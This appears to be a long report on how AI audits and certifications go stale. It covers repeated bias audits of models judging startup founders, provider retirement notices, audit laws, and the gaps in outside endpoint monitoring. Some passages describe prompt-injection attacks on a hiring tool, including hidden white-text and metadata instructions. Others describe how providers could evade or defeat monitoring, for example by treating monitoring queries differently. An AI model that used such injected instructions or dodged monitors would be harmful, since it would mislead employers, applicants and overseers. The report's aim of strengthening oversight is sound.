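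An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much computation the training used instead of how much the model's behavior changed. Training normally takes about six operations per weight for each token. If Richter and colleagues' examples averaged 300 tokens, each of their task-trained copies took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is less than one hundred-millionth of the bill's threshold, yet it measurably raised toxicity in a small model. A compute threshold would also miss changes that involve no training, such as the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

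The Code and SB 53 would also not cover many of the changes that outside monitors have detected. Both place these duties on the companies that develop the models, while most of the 37 suspected changes in the logprob study happened at companies that host other developers' models. A host that quantizes a model or moves it to new chips would probably not have to report the change under either. Both also focus on severe harms. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An update that made a model's job summaries less fair to women could be material for the recruitment firm and still fall far short of that threshold.

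## When an earlier assessment goes stale

Fairness reports are usually dated, but they rarely include enough information for a later reader to tell whether their findings still hold. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it correctly describes what the audited model identifier returns. This period depends on how the result is worded as well as on the model. For example, "graduates of elite universities get more money" can stay true long after "graduates of elite universities get 17,000 euros more" has become false.

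A provider can end this period in two ways. In version drift, the model behind the identifier stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers the model, for example through new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025 was one case. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model, as Together AI did when it redirected a Mistral model to Ministral. Some updates are hard to classify. For example, GPT-4o got new weights in April 2025, but OpenAI treated it as the same model. Facchini sorted providers' documents into the two categories and followed the provider's own description in such cases.

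### The same audit a year apart

Facchini measured how long an audit lasts by repeating one. The design comes from research on hiring, in which experimenters send employers identical applications under different names. Here the prompt told a language model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning tool, and answer whether it would invest and how many euros. Only the founder varied. There were 36 names, signalling gender and six origins, and six universities. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua counted as elite, while Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology did not. That makes 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times per pitch, or 5,400 calls:

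| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

By the second date, three of the four original models were no longer available to the audit. Mistral had retired its model on 31 May 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash a day later, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI still served its model, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, under the same name.

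For each effect, the study reports Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. GPT-4.1 gave elite graduates 16,950 euros more than the others in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026. The standard deviation was about 36,000 and then 35,000 euros, so *d* fell from 0.47 to 0.37. These are five of the nine effects that the audit measured:

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 | Corrected p-value, by call | Corrected p-value, by name |
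|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | below 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |

The p-values are for the change between the two Septembers. A joint test of all nine effects found a change in the overall pattern (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest test, which uses the Holm correction. This correction multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The p-value for French names was 0.015 before the correction and 0.131 after it.

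The last two columns show the results of different tests. The test by call counts every answer as separate evidence and shows whether GPT-4.1 now responds differently to these particular prompts, which is all a change detector needs. A regulator who wants to know how the model treats French founders needs the test by name, which assesses whether the change would also appear with other names. The French result in that test is based on only six names.

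Even the test by call can mislead, because all the calls from one day may share that day's mixture of servers. The October run is the only measure of GPT-4.1's ordinary variation. The elite effect moved by about 0.01 between September and October 2026, compared with 0.10 over the previous year, but the effect for female founders moved as much in those five weeks as it had in the previous year. Other models were less steady. In one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite effect was 0.27 in the first half and 0.42 in the second. If GPT-4.1 sometimes varies that much, the difference between the two Septembers is within its ordinary variation.

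The joint result calls for caution for other reasons too. Its p-value comes from a standard formula that tends to give values that are too low when a study has few names and tests many effects at once. Facchini guarded against this in the tests of single effects but reports no such safeguard for the joint one. The responses from 2025 also have no label showing which model answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the claim that GPT-4.1 produced them rests on the code that collected them. The prompts, at least, were identical byte for byte. The hypotheses about drift came after the first two rounds of data, so the paper presents these results as a check of whether the data fit the theory, not as a confirmatory test.

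The clearest change in a model whose name stayed the same appeared over five weeks. In Claude Fable 5.1, the elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, with a corrected p-value of 0.009 by name. Multiplying that by five, for the five models compared, still leaves it just under 0.05. The share of answers offering exactly 420,000 euros rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. The label returned with each response was the same in both months. In October, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so something about the service may have changed during the run. With one repeat per model, Facchini can't tell whether this was a lasting change or noise.

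Whether the 2025 finding about GPT-4.1 was out of date depends on how large a change the user would accept. Further tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite effect, but not one of 0.10. Someone who had decided in advance to accept changes of up to 0.20 could have kept using the old figure for a year.

### Why the logprob study saw no change at OpenAI

Chauvin and colleagues recorded no alarms at OpenAI in their field study. This doesn't contradict the result for GPT-4.1, partly because their tracking ran from June to December 2025 and so covered at most the first three and a half months of the year between the two audits.

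Their alarm rule also required a very large shift. Suppose GPT-4.1 gave elite graduates either 85,000 or 185,000 euros, each half the time. Moving 4 percentage points of probability to the lower amount would reduce the average by 4,000 euros, about as much as the elite gap shrank. The two logprobs would move by only about 0.08 each, while the rule required an average shift above 1.0. The monitor also recorded only the first token of the reply to the prompt "x", whereas an investment decision depends on a long prompt and the amount comes several tokens into the answer.

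According to Facchini's summary of OpenAI's documentation, the configuration of OpenAI's infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can change the output of the same model. Such changes could have altered the investment decisions slightly without triggering the alarm. The documentation gives no dates, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the configuration changed between the two audits.

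### How much warning providers give

On 29 October 2026, Facchini collected 43 passages on model changes from the public documents of six companies. For generally available models, these were the promised notice periods and what happened to the models in the study:

| Company | Stated notice before retirement | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for the GPT-4.1 snapshot, announced in October 2026 |
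| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet among the models studied |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Documents give only the removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a model would stay stable or that the company would announce changes, though private contracts with large customers may differ. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so no second person judged the borderline cases.

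Facchini stresses that no notice period covers the year between the two audits. That is a demanding standard, since an organization that depends on a model needs only enough notice to test its successor. The October run on Claude made 5,400 calls in 66 minutes, so three months is ample for the automated part of an audit and perhaps also for hiring an independent auditor. Three days is probably too short for either.

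Version drift is the harder problem, because providers usually don't date it. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that its fixed versions would stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did date one such change, the redeployment of Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Customers can learn of most retirements from the provider's website. For example, Google's changelog listed the redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash on 8 October. Outside monitoring is more useful for changes that providers don't publish.

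### Findings that outlive the model

A finding can still hold after the model changes. The elite effect was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, which covered ten models from five developers. With six different pitches, it was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini attributes the pattern to similar training data, in which investors have typically rewarded an elite education.

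This leads to what the paper calls a theory of evidence anchoring. The theory distinguishes cases by whether a property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and whether the organization responsible for the system controls changes to it. When a whole class shares a bias and the organization buys its model from a provider, the bias persists after the evidence about it expires. One of the paper's remedies is to audit the class by testing the same property across a provider's successive models.

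The study is weak evidence about how often properties persist, because Facchini deliberately chose a bias that was likely to be large and present in every model. GPT-4.1's premium for French names, measured in the same audit, disappeared within a year.

A persistent bias can also change enough to reverse an audit's result. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded about 62% of elite graduates and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4, funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If the four-fifths rule applied to university background, the old model would have passed and the new one would have failed. Among funded founders, however, the gap in amounts between the two groups fell from about 30,000 euros to 9,400. An auditor who retested only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

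For Mistral's models, whether the elite gap grew or shrank depends on how it is measured. The gap fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros, but the standardized gap (*d*) rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the amounts became much less spread out. An old assessment can therefore be compared with a new one only if both use the same measure and the same prompts.

In a joint test, the successor differed from the original in all four pairs of models. But three of the pairs compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026, so those differences might partly reflect the year that had passed. OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. Their elite gap was 12,966 euros for the old model and 24,987 for the new one, but even that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the other comparisons.

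Some findings still apply after a model changes. If all ten models tested were biased, there is good reason to suspect the eleventh, and an investment fund shouldn't discard that warning when its provider releases an update. Those results are much less useful for predicting how large the next model's bias will be. It is riskier to assume that a favourable finding still holds, because one model's clean result does little to rule out a bias in a newly trained successor.

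### Assessments with stated conditions

Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for it to hold, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway. They also want it to define in advance what counts as a material change. In what they call live certification, somebody keeps a current record of these conditions. If one changes materially, the certification is automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviews it. A simpler alternative is a certificate that expires on a fixed date.

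The schedule of checks depends on how quickly each part of a company or system changes:

| What the claim depends on | When to check it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security practices | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | When they happen |
| API behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | Continuously and automatically |

Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in information security and aviation. Organizations certified in information security have to maintain their controls continuously. An aviation organization has to apply for an amended approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. AI developers change their products far more often, and the field has not agreed on what should trigger a new certification. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, but also ask auditors not to overreact.

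When a fingerprint changes, it is better to flag the earlier assessment and run a short test than to withdraw it. Facchini would treat a changed fingerprint, like a retirement notice or a redirect, as a trigger for a new audit. That is too strict for fingerprints, because an endpoint as unstable as DeepInfra's could never stay certified.

### One record, four events

Suppose an assessor tests the recruitment firm's system on 1 March. The assessor writes 2,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and a program scores how favourable the system's summary of each application is. On average, the scores for men and women differ by 1 point out of 100. The assessor also tries 50 known ways of hiding instructions in an application, such as white text telling the model to praise the applicant, and two of them work.

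The record has two findings, one on fairness and one on security, and these conditions:

| Condition | Value on 1 March | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated snapshot from one provider | Outsiders in part, through fingerprints and retirement notices |
| System prompt | The exact text | The firm |
| Use | Summaries for office jobs, read by a recruiter | The firm |
| Attacks | The 50 methods tested | Anyone who follows security research |
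| Expiry date | 1 March of the next year | Anyone |

The fairness finding has a tolerance of 3 points. Four events follow.

**A fingerprint change that leaves the findings valid.** On 12 April the endpoint's fingerprint changes and stays changed. The record's status switches from valid to flagged. The assessor sends the saved applications again and finds a difference of 1.4 points, within the tolerance. The same two attacks still work. Both findings become valid again, and the assessor keeps the answers from March for later comparisons.

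**A new system prompt.** On 3 June the firm adds a sentence telling the model to point out gaps in employment. An outside monitor of the endpoint doesn't detect the change, but the prompt no longer matches the one on record, which suspends both findings. The assessor needs a new fairness test that includes realistic gaps. Rerunning the old test would not be enough, because the two applications in each pair have the same work history and the new sentence would affect both equally. Among real applicants, women might have more career breaks, so their summaries could get worse on average.

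The firm deletes the sentence instead. That makes the condition true again, so the old findings are valid again if nothing else has changed. They still don't cover the people who applied while the sentence was in use.

On 14 September the provider announces that it will shut down the snapshot in three months. The findings remain valid, but their expiry date moves up from March to 14 December. The firm can use the three months to test the successor, which needs its own record. If someone rejected in May complains in January, the old record will still describe the system that summarized that person's application.

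**A new attack.** On 20 October researchers publish a way of hiding instructions in a document's metadata. The model, prompt and fingerprint are unchanged. The earlier result, that two of the 50 old attacks worked, is still true, but the firm can no longer conclude that applicants would find it hard to manipulate their summaries. The security finding is suspended until the assessor has tried the new method. The fairness finding stays valid, so the record needs a separate status for each finding.

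### When the system stays the same

By Facchini's definition, the security finding would still have been valid after the new attack, because the identifier still returned the same answers. That definition suits a measurement, but people usually rely on an assessment to predict how the system will perform in use, and that prediction can be wrong even when the measurement is still accurate. Brundage and colleagues take the broader view, and include changes in surrounding software and in users' behaviour among the reasons a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

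An assessment can also go stale when the applicants change, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a screening tool recommends everyone with at least five years' experience. In spring, 60% of male applicants and 54% of female applicants qualify, so women's selection rate is 0.90 of men's. In autumn the firm advertises junior positions, and the shares fall to 30% and 21%. The ratio is now 0.70, below the four-fifths limit. Giving a model access to new tools can have a similar effect. A model that only writes summaries can't send a mistaken rejection letter, but the same model could if it were connected to the firm's email account.

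Sometimes a steady fingerprint is even bad news. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. If somebody publishes a jailbreak and the endpoint's answers stay exactly the same for months, the provider may not have fixed the weakness. (It could also have added a filter that the monitor's harmless prompts never trigger.)

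Outside monitoring of an endpoint can therefore directly check only one of the conditions in the imagined record. A complete warning system would also need to track published attacks, which outsiders can do, and changes in the firm's prompts, tools and applicants, which they mostly can't.

### Fixed intervals in New York City and Illinois

Lawmakers have mostly avoided having to detect changes by giving assessments a fixed expiry date. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, forbids employers to use such a tool if its latest bias audit is more than a year old. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race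 or ethnicity, and compare the rates. The law does not require employers to take any specific action on the results, but other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The audit normally uses records of the tool's past decisions, and the law doesn't limit how old they may be. An audit from January 2026 could use decisions from 2024 and remain usable until January 2027. If the vendor had switched to a new model in 2025, the audit would have been out of date when it was finished. The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't list the model version among the required details. Its guidance also doesn't mention auditing sooner if the tool is updated. Three of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025 became unavailable three to four months before a one-year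 certificate would have expired.

Past decisions do have an advantage over invented applications because they show how the tool treated real applicants. A yearly audit would eventually catch the shift to junior positions in the example above, but the deadline works only if somebody enforces it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state's Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and reviewed compliance.

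Illinois also chose a yearly interval, but for reviewing company procedures, which change more slowly. Its SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. A model update in March would not by itself make the audit obsolete, because the auditor examined how the company handles updates in general.

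Illinois ties reporting on the models themselves to events. Like California, it requires a developer to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed also required summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It left developers to describe how they decide when a modification is substantial. This combination resembles the first two rows of the schedule that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it has no equivalent of the third, which is continuous monitoring of how a deployed model behaves.

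If an audit expires on a fixed date, nobody has to detect a change or argue about whether it was material, and the new audit can take account of attacks and uses that fingerprinting would not reveal. But any single interval will be too long for some endpoints and unnecessarily short for others. In the logprob field study, 29 endpoints had at least one suspected change within months, while the other 160 had none.

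A law could combine the two approaches by letting an assessment lapse after a year or when one of its conditions fails, whichever comes first. New York could start by requiring employers to publish, alongside the audit, the model version and the date the system prompt last changed. Outsiders could then compare the published version with retirement notices and check its endpoint for changes. They would still depend on the employer to report changes to the system prompt.

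## What outside monitoring misses and what providers could supply

Outsiders can check an endpoint cheaply only if its interface exposes an output that is sensitive to model changes, and the newest interfaces often don't. Logprob tracking needs token probabilities, which only 23% of responding OpenRouter endpoints returned. B3IT needs a temperature at or near zero and a first token the customer can see.

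### Interfaces that block the cheap tests

Some restrictions make monitoring more expensive but don't prevent it. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted requests for one. A monitor can request 16 tokens and use only the first. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed, this would raise the cost of hourly logprob tracking from 14 cents a year to about $1.72.

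Models that always reason before answering are a bigger obstacle. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature and logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so neither of the cheap methods works on them as designed. Customers can avoid the restriction in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by switching reasoning off.

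Other companies have made similar changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs customers to omit the temperature setting. Both models always reason, so a request with a small token limit can use all of its tokens on reasoning and return no text. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that Amazon's cloud service accepts for the previous version of Fable. Google began ignoring the temperature setting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans for future generations to reject requests that include it.

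Google has also withdrawn logprobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, but when J_Kvt asked on the company's developer forum why they had stopped working, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt was told that the change was intended for all 3.x models. Google's *Interactions API* presents a newer interface as the company's primary one for Gemini. LossFunctionary, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found no logprob settings there either, and this omission was also intended.

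Providers have a reason to withhold logprobs that is unrelated to avoiding scrutiny. Researchers have used logprobs to reconstruct prompts and work out proprietary details of closed models, including the weights of one layer, as Chauvin and colleagues point out.

A fixed temperature of 1 removes most of the advantage of border inputs. Detecting a small update with a tied prompt takes about 10,000 times as many replies at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.01.

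A monitor may not know that the temperature is fixed. OpenRouter accepts a temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 but silently ignores it. A monitor that requests a temperature of zero would still get randomly drawn tokens. Since many prompts have more than one plausible first token, it would seem to find many border inputs, most of them nearly useless for detecting small changes. A hit rate far above the 6% maximum in the laboratory tests is therefore a warning sign that the setting is being ignored.

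Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. This is also weak evidence about the most expensive models, because the search left out endpoints whose input and output prices averaged more than $0.50 per million tokens. The average is $24 for Claude Fable 5.2 and, at the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, $30 for that model. Two of the endpoints in the search failed because of hidden reasoning. Amazon's service didn't return the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the researchers could not see the first token that either model produced.

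Tests that compare many randomly drawn answers, such as Stability Monitor's, don't need logprobs or a temperature of zero. But the customer pays for the model's reasoning tokens. If each of 800 replies from GPT-6 Astra took 200 tokens of reasoning, one fingerprint would cost about $8. Taking one every four hours would cost about $17,500 a year, and taking one a week would cost about $416. It's also unclear how sensitive such a test would be, because the reasoning could offset or amplify the effect of a small model change before the answer appears.

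### Systems that public queries don't reach

Outside monitors have no endpoint through which to query models that a company uses only internally, and even a perfect test of a public endpoint would provide no information about them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover these models because a model can do harm without being offered to customers. For example, a company might let an unreleased model write and run code on its own servers.

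Access can also depend on who the customer is. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organizations that have passed one of its verification programs. A monitor with an ordinary account could fingerprint Fable every hour and still not detect a change to the safeguards on Mythos.

Chat products and agent software add their own system prompts, tools and stored conversation history to the model. A monitor could automate queries through the app instead of the API, but its stored history might make the answers it gets differ from those other users get. With agent software, an assessor may care more about actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, than about the text the agent writes, and a one-token test doesn't measure those actions.

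Changes to filters are hard to detect from outside because harmless test prompts are unlikely to trigger them. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 that can decline a request on a sensitive subject, and customers can choose to have declined requests sent to an older Claude model. If Anthropic made its biology filter stricter or looser, a fingerprint based on a harmless prompt such as the letter "x" would stay the same. A monitor could send prompts close to the filter's boundary, but the provider might mistake them for attempted misuse.

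Some safeguards leave no trace in the reply. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior asynchronously, without delaying the answer, and the system raises alerts when necessary. A customer can't tell from the answer whether this monitoring is still on. Testers also can't learn from an account that sends no suspicious requests whether a provider still suspends accounts that send many of them over several weeks. This is a serious gap for assessments of dangerous misuse, which may rely on such safeguards as much as on the model's refusals.

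### Faults that affect only some requests

A fault on a public endpoint can also escape notice if most requests avoid it. In the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The chance that three independent queries meet such a fault at least once is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. Rarer faults need far more queries:

| Share of requests affected | Chance that three queries meet the fault | Queries needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
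|---|---|---|
| 16% | 41% | 18 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 0.8% | 2.4% | 373 |

A single faulty response may not be enough to raise an alarm. In the B3IT field study, each daily check sent five border inputs three times each. If each input is evenly split between two tokens and the faulty server always returns a third token, a lasting fault on 16% of requests would raise the average distance from 0.25 to only about 0.34. About 3% of checks would reach the threshold of 0.5. Because the study counted a change only if the distance stayed above the threshold for at least four days, it would almost certainly have missed this fault.

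The alarm rule in the logprob study would probably have missed this fault too. For 16% of the replies to move the average by 1.0, the faulty server would have to shift their logprobs by more than 6, changing the probabilities about 500-fold. The fault would also have to last a full day to trigger the alarm.

In the B3IT example, the data would have been enough to find the fault. Over a week, the study collected 105 replies from an endpoint with five border inputs, and about 17 would have come from the faulty server. A monitor that had never seen the third token could raise an alarm after a few of these. The average distance hides them because it mixes them with the ordinary variation of the other 88 replies. A rule that counts very unlikely replies, as *API-TAIL* does for resellers, suits partial faults better.

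These figures assume that each request is routed independently. With sticky routing, a monitor whose requests keep going to healthy servers may never find the fault, however many queries it sends. Spreading the queries over several accounts would help. If the fault affected 16% of accounts, a set of ten would have an 83% chance of including at least one affected account.

When a change affects only requests on certain subjects, sending more queries doesn't help detect it unless they cover those subjects. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. If it had affected requests at random, about 10,000 queries would probably have included an affected one. But it applied to requests about building frontier AI, so a million queries on other subjects would have missed it.

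Finally, a provider could treat monitoring queries differently from other requests. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could create detectable inconsistencies, and that being caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That is a reasonable deterrent for a large company that many people monitor with different prompts, but a weaker one for a small host that one research group checks with a published method.

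### What providers could add

Providers could close some of these gaps by supplying more evidence themselves. The options differ in what they prove and in whom outsiders would have to trust:

| Addition | What it can show | Main cost | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version label on each reply | Which version the provider reports using | Very little | The provider |
| Advance notice | When the provider plans to change or retire a model | Less freedom to make changes | The provider |
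| Comparison with a trusted copy | Whether sampled answers fit the assessed model | Running a second copy | Whoever holds the copy |
| Compact proof | Whether the model's internal values fit the assessed weights | A little extra work per answer, plus the checking | Whoever holds the copy |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That one answer came from a particular set of weights | Minutes of computing per proof | Whoever recorded which weights were assessed |
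| Trusted hardware | Which software and weights a machine loaded | Suitable chips and a more rigid setup | The chip's manufacturer |

Version labels are the easiest for providers to introduce. Customers often have only the model's name to go by. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version, but the only snapshot it lists for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra", without a date. If OpenAI updated the model without renaming it, customers couldn't tell from the name that it had changed.

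In 2023, OpenAI introduced a more detailed label, a field called system_fingerprint that identified the server configuration behind a reply. A monitor that saves this label can check whether an alarm coincides with a new configuration, which would make a server change a likely explanation. However, the label doesn't describe the change, and outsiders depend on the company to update it whenever a relevant change occurs.

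The label is also more useful if the server that generates the answer writes it. When Anthropic's router sent Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for another version, a label copied from the request would still have shown the requested model, but one written by the server could have exposed the mistake.

Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that providers have a duty to announce changes. A version label alone may not explain a change in behavior. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose while its label stayed the same. If the label had also covered filters, default settings and infrastructure, it would have been easier to tell whether the rise was noise.

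Advance notice mostly concerns retirement. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September 2027 as the earliest date Amazon's service could stop offering the model, a year after its launch there, with a winding-down period of at least six months. That is long enough to test a successor, but AWS is promising that the model will remain available, and an assessment also depends on the model staying the same. Facchini argues that notice periods can't count as evidence while providers keep them in documentation they can edit at any time. Customers could enforce a notice period that was written into a contract.

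Labels and notices also become more credible when outsiders monitor the endpoint. If the answers change permanently but the label doesn't, the provider has a discrepancy to explain. Monitoring therefore makes it riskier to publish a false or incomplete record, and it costs a few dollars a year on endpoints that allow the cheap tests. A monitor still can't confirm that a label is correct, because many different changes would produce the same alarm.

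### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Someone with a copy of the assessed model can check individual answers. Chauvin and colleagues describe one method for this, Token-DiFR, which compares the provider's tokens with those of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so two servers with the same model, settings and seed should draw the same tokens, except where rounding differences change the choice.

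The checker can give its copy of the model the same prompt and the provider's answer so far, then compare the copy's next token with the provider's at each position. Suppose rounding makes an honest server differ from the copy at 1% of positions, and a quantized model differs at 3%. Over 300 tokens, the honest server would differ about three times and the quantized model about nine times. If the differences were independent, an alarm set at seven or more would catch the quantized model about 80% of the time and wrongly flag the honest server about 3% of the time. A few ordinary answers could therefore be enough to detect quantization, whereas several of the text-only tests could barely detect it at 8 bits.

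The method would also work at a temperature of 1, which is useful now that some interfaces fix it there. But the provider has to disclose the seed and the exact settings, and the checker has to know the full prompt, including any hidden system prompt. For open-weight models, anyone with suitable chips can run the reference copy. For closed models, the developer would have to give the weights to a third party or let an assessor run a sealed copy on its premises. The assessor would need to record a hash of the weights on the day of the assessment, so that nobody could later update the reference copy along with the product.

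Instead of tokens, TOPLOC compares numbers that the model calculates while producing an answer. The provider condenses some of these numbers into a short code using locality-sensitive hashing. Unlike most hashes, which change completely if the input changes slightly, this kind stays similar for similar inputs, so it can tolerate rounding differences between chips. The checker calculates the same numbers from its own copy of the weights and compares the codes. Chauvin and colleagues credit the method with considerably reducing the overhead of proving an answer, but note that it still needs the provider's cooperation.

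A code for internal values may not cover the last step, in which the software draws a token. One of the Claude faults in 2025 sometimes dropped the most probable token at that step, so the internal values could have matched the copy while the answers got worse. Comparing tokens would be the better check for such a fault, and a provider could supply both the code and the tokens.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

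Both kinds of comparison require someone outside the production system to hold the weights, but zero-knowledge proofs don't. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that an answer came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof without seeing them.

The obstacle is speed. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, and that the proof is about 200 kilobytes. They consider this overhead prohibitive for fast commercial servers. Proofs for the largest models would presumably take much longer.

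A provider could prove a sample of its answers instead of all of them. At five minutes per proof, one machine could produce 288 proofs a day. If an outsider chose 20 answers a day at random, there would be a 97% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that sends 16% of requests to the wrong weights. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the chance would be 15%. The outsider would have to choose the answers after customers had received them. Otherwise, the provider could use the right model only for the answers it knew it would have to prove.

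Trusted hardware is probably more practical for large models. When a machine starts, a protected part of its chip computes a hash of the software and weights being loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can compare the signed hash with the one recorded during the assessment. This method doesn't require a proof for each answer, but a leaked key or a flaw in the chip's protection would make the signature worthless. The customer also needs to know that requests go to the machine that signed the hash.

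The signed code changes after any update to the software it covers, even a harmless one. A company that updates its servers every few days would need somebody to approve each new version, or its assessments would be suspended most of the time. Approved software can also contain bugs. In August 2025, a signature could have confirmed that Anthropic's servers were running the software the company had installed, even though that software contained a compiler bug.

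None of these proofs automatically covers the system prompt. An unauthorized edit at xAI in May 2025 changed Grok's system prompt, and a proof about the weights alone would not have detected it. The provider could include in the proof a code computed from the prompt, which would reveal that the prompt had changed without making the prompt public. Filters and tools would need to be covered in a similar way.

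Companies that host open-weight models would be a good place to start, because the reference weights are already public. A host could let customers choose a seed, and could return the seed with each answer, without revealing its own secrets.

### Assessors inside the companies

Providers could also reveal more by allowing outside audits. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can judge mainly the properties of a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers the top two not yet feasible.

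Two companies set up closer arrangements with outside evaluators in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

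Whether these terms cover changes after release matters a lot to people who rely on an earlier assessment. Broad access might let METR's staff look up when Anthropic changed a system prompt or a filter, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to tell them. At OpenAI, coverage depends on each organization's scope. An assessor whose scope is a single new model before its launch could never learn of an update three months later.

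Useful terms would require the company to give the assessor a dated record of every change to the assessed system, including internal versions and safeguards, and would let the assessor repeat the original tests. They would also limit publication delays. A redaction may leave the main conclusion intact, but a warning that an assessment is out of date loses much of its value if it is published two months late. An assessor could publish only the status of each finding, valid or flagged, and leave the details for a later report. The status alone would reveal very little about the company's technology.

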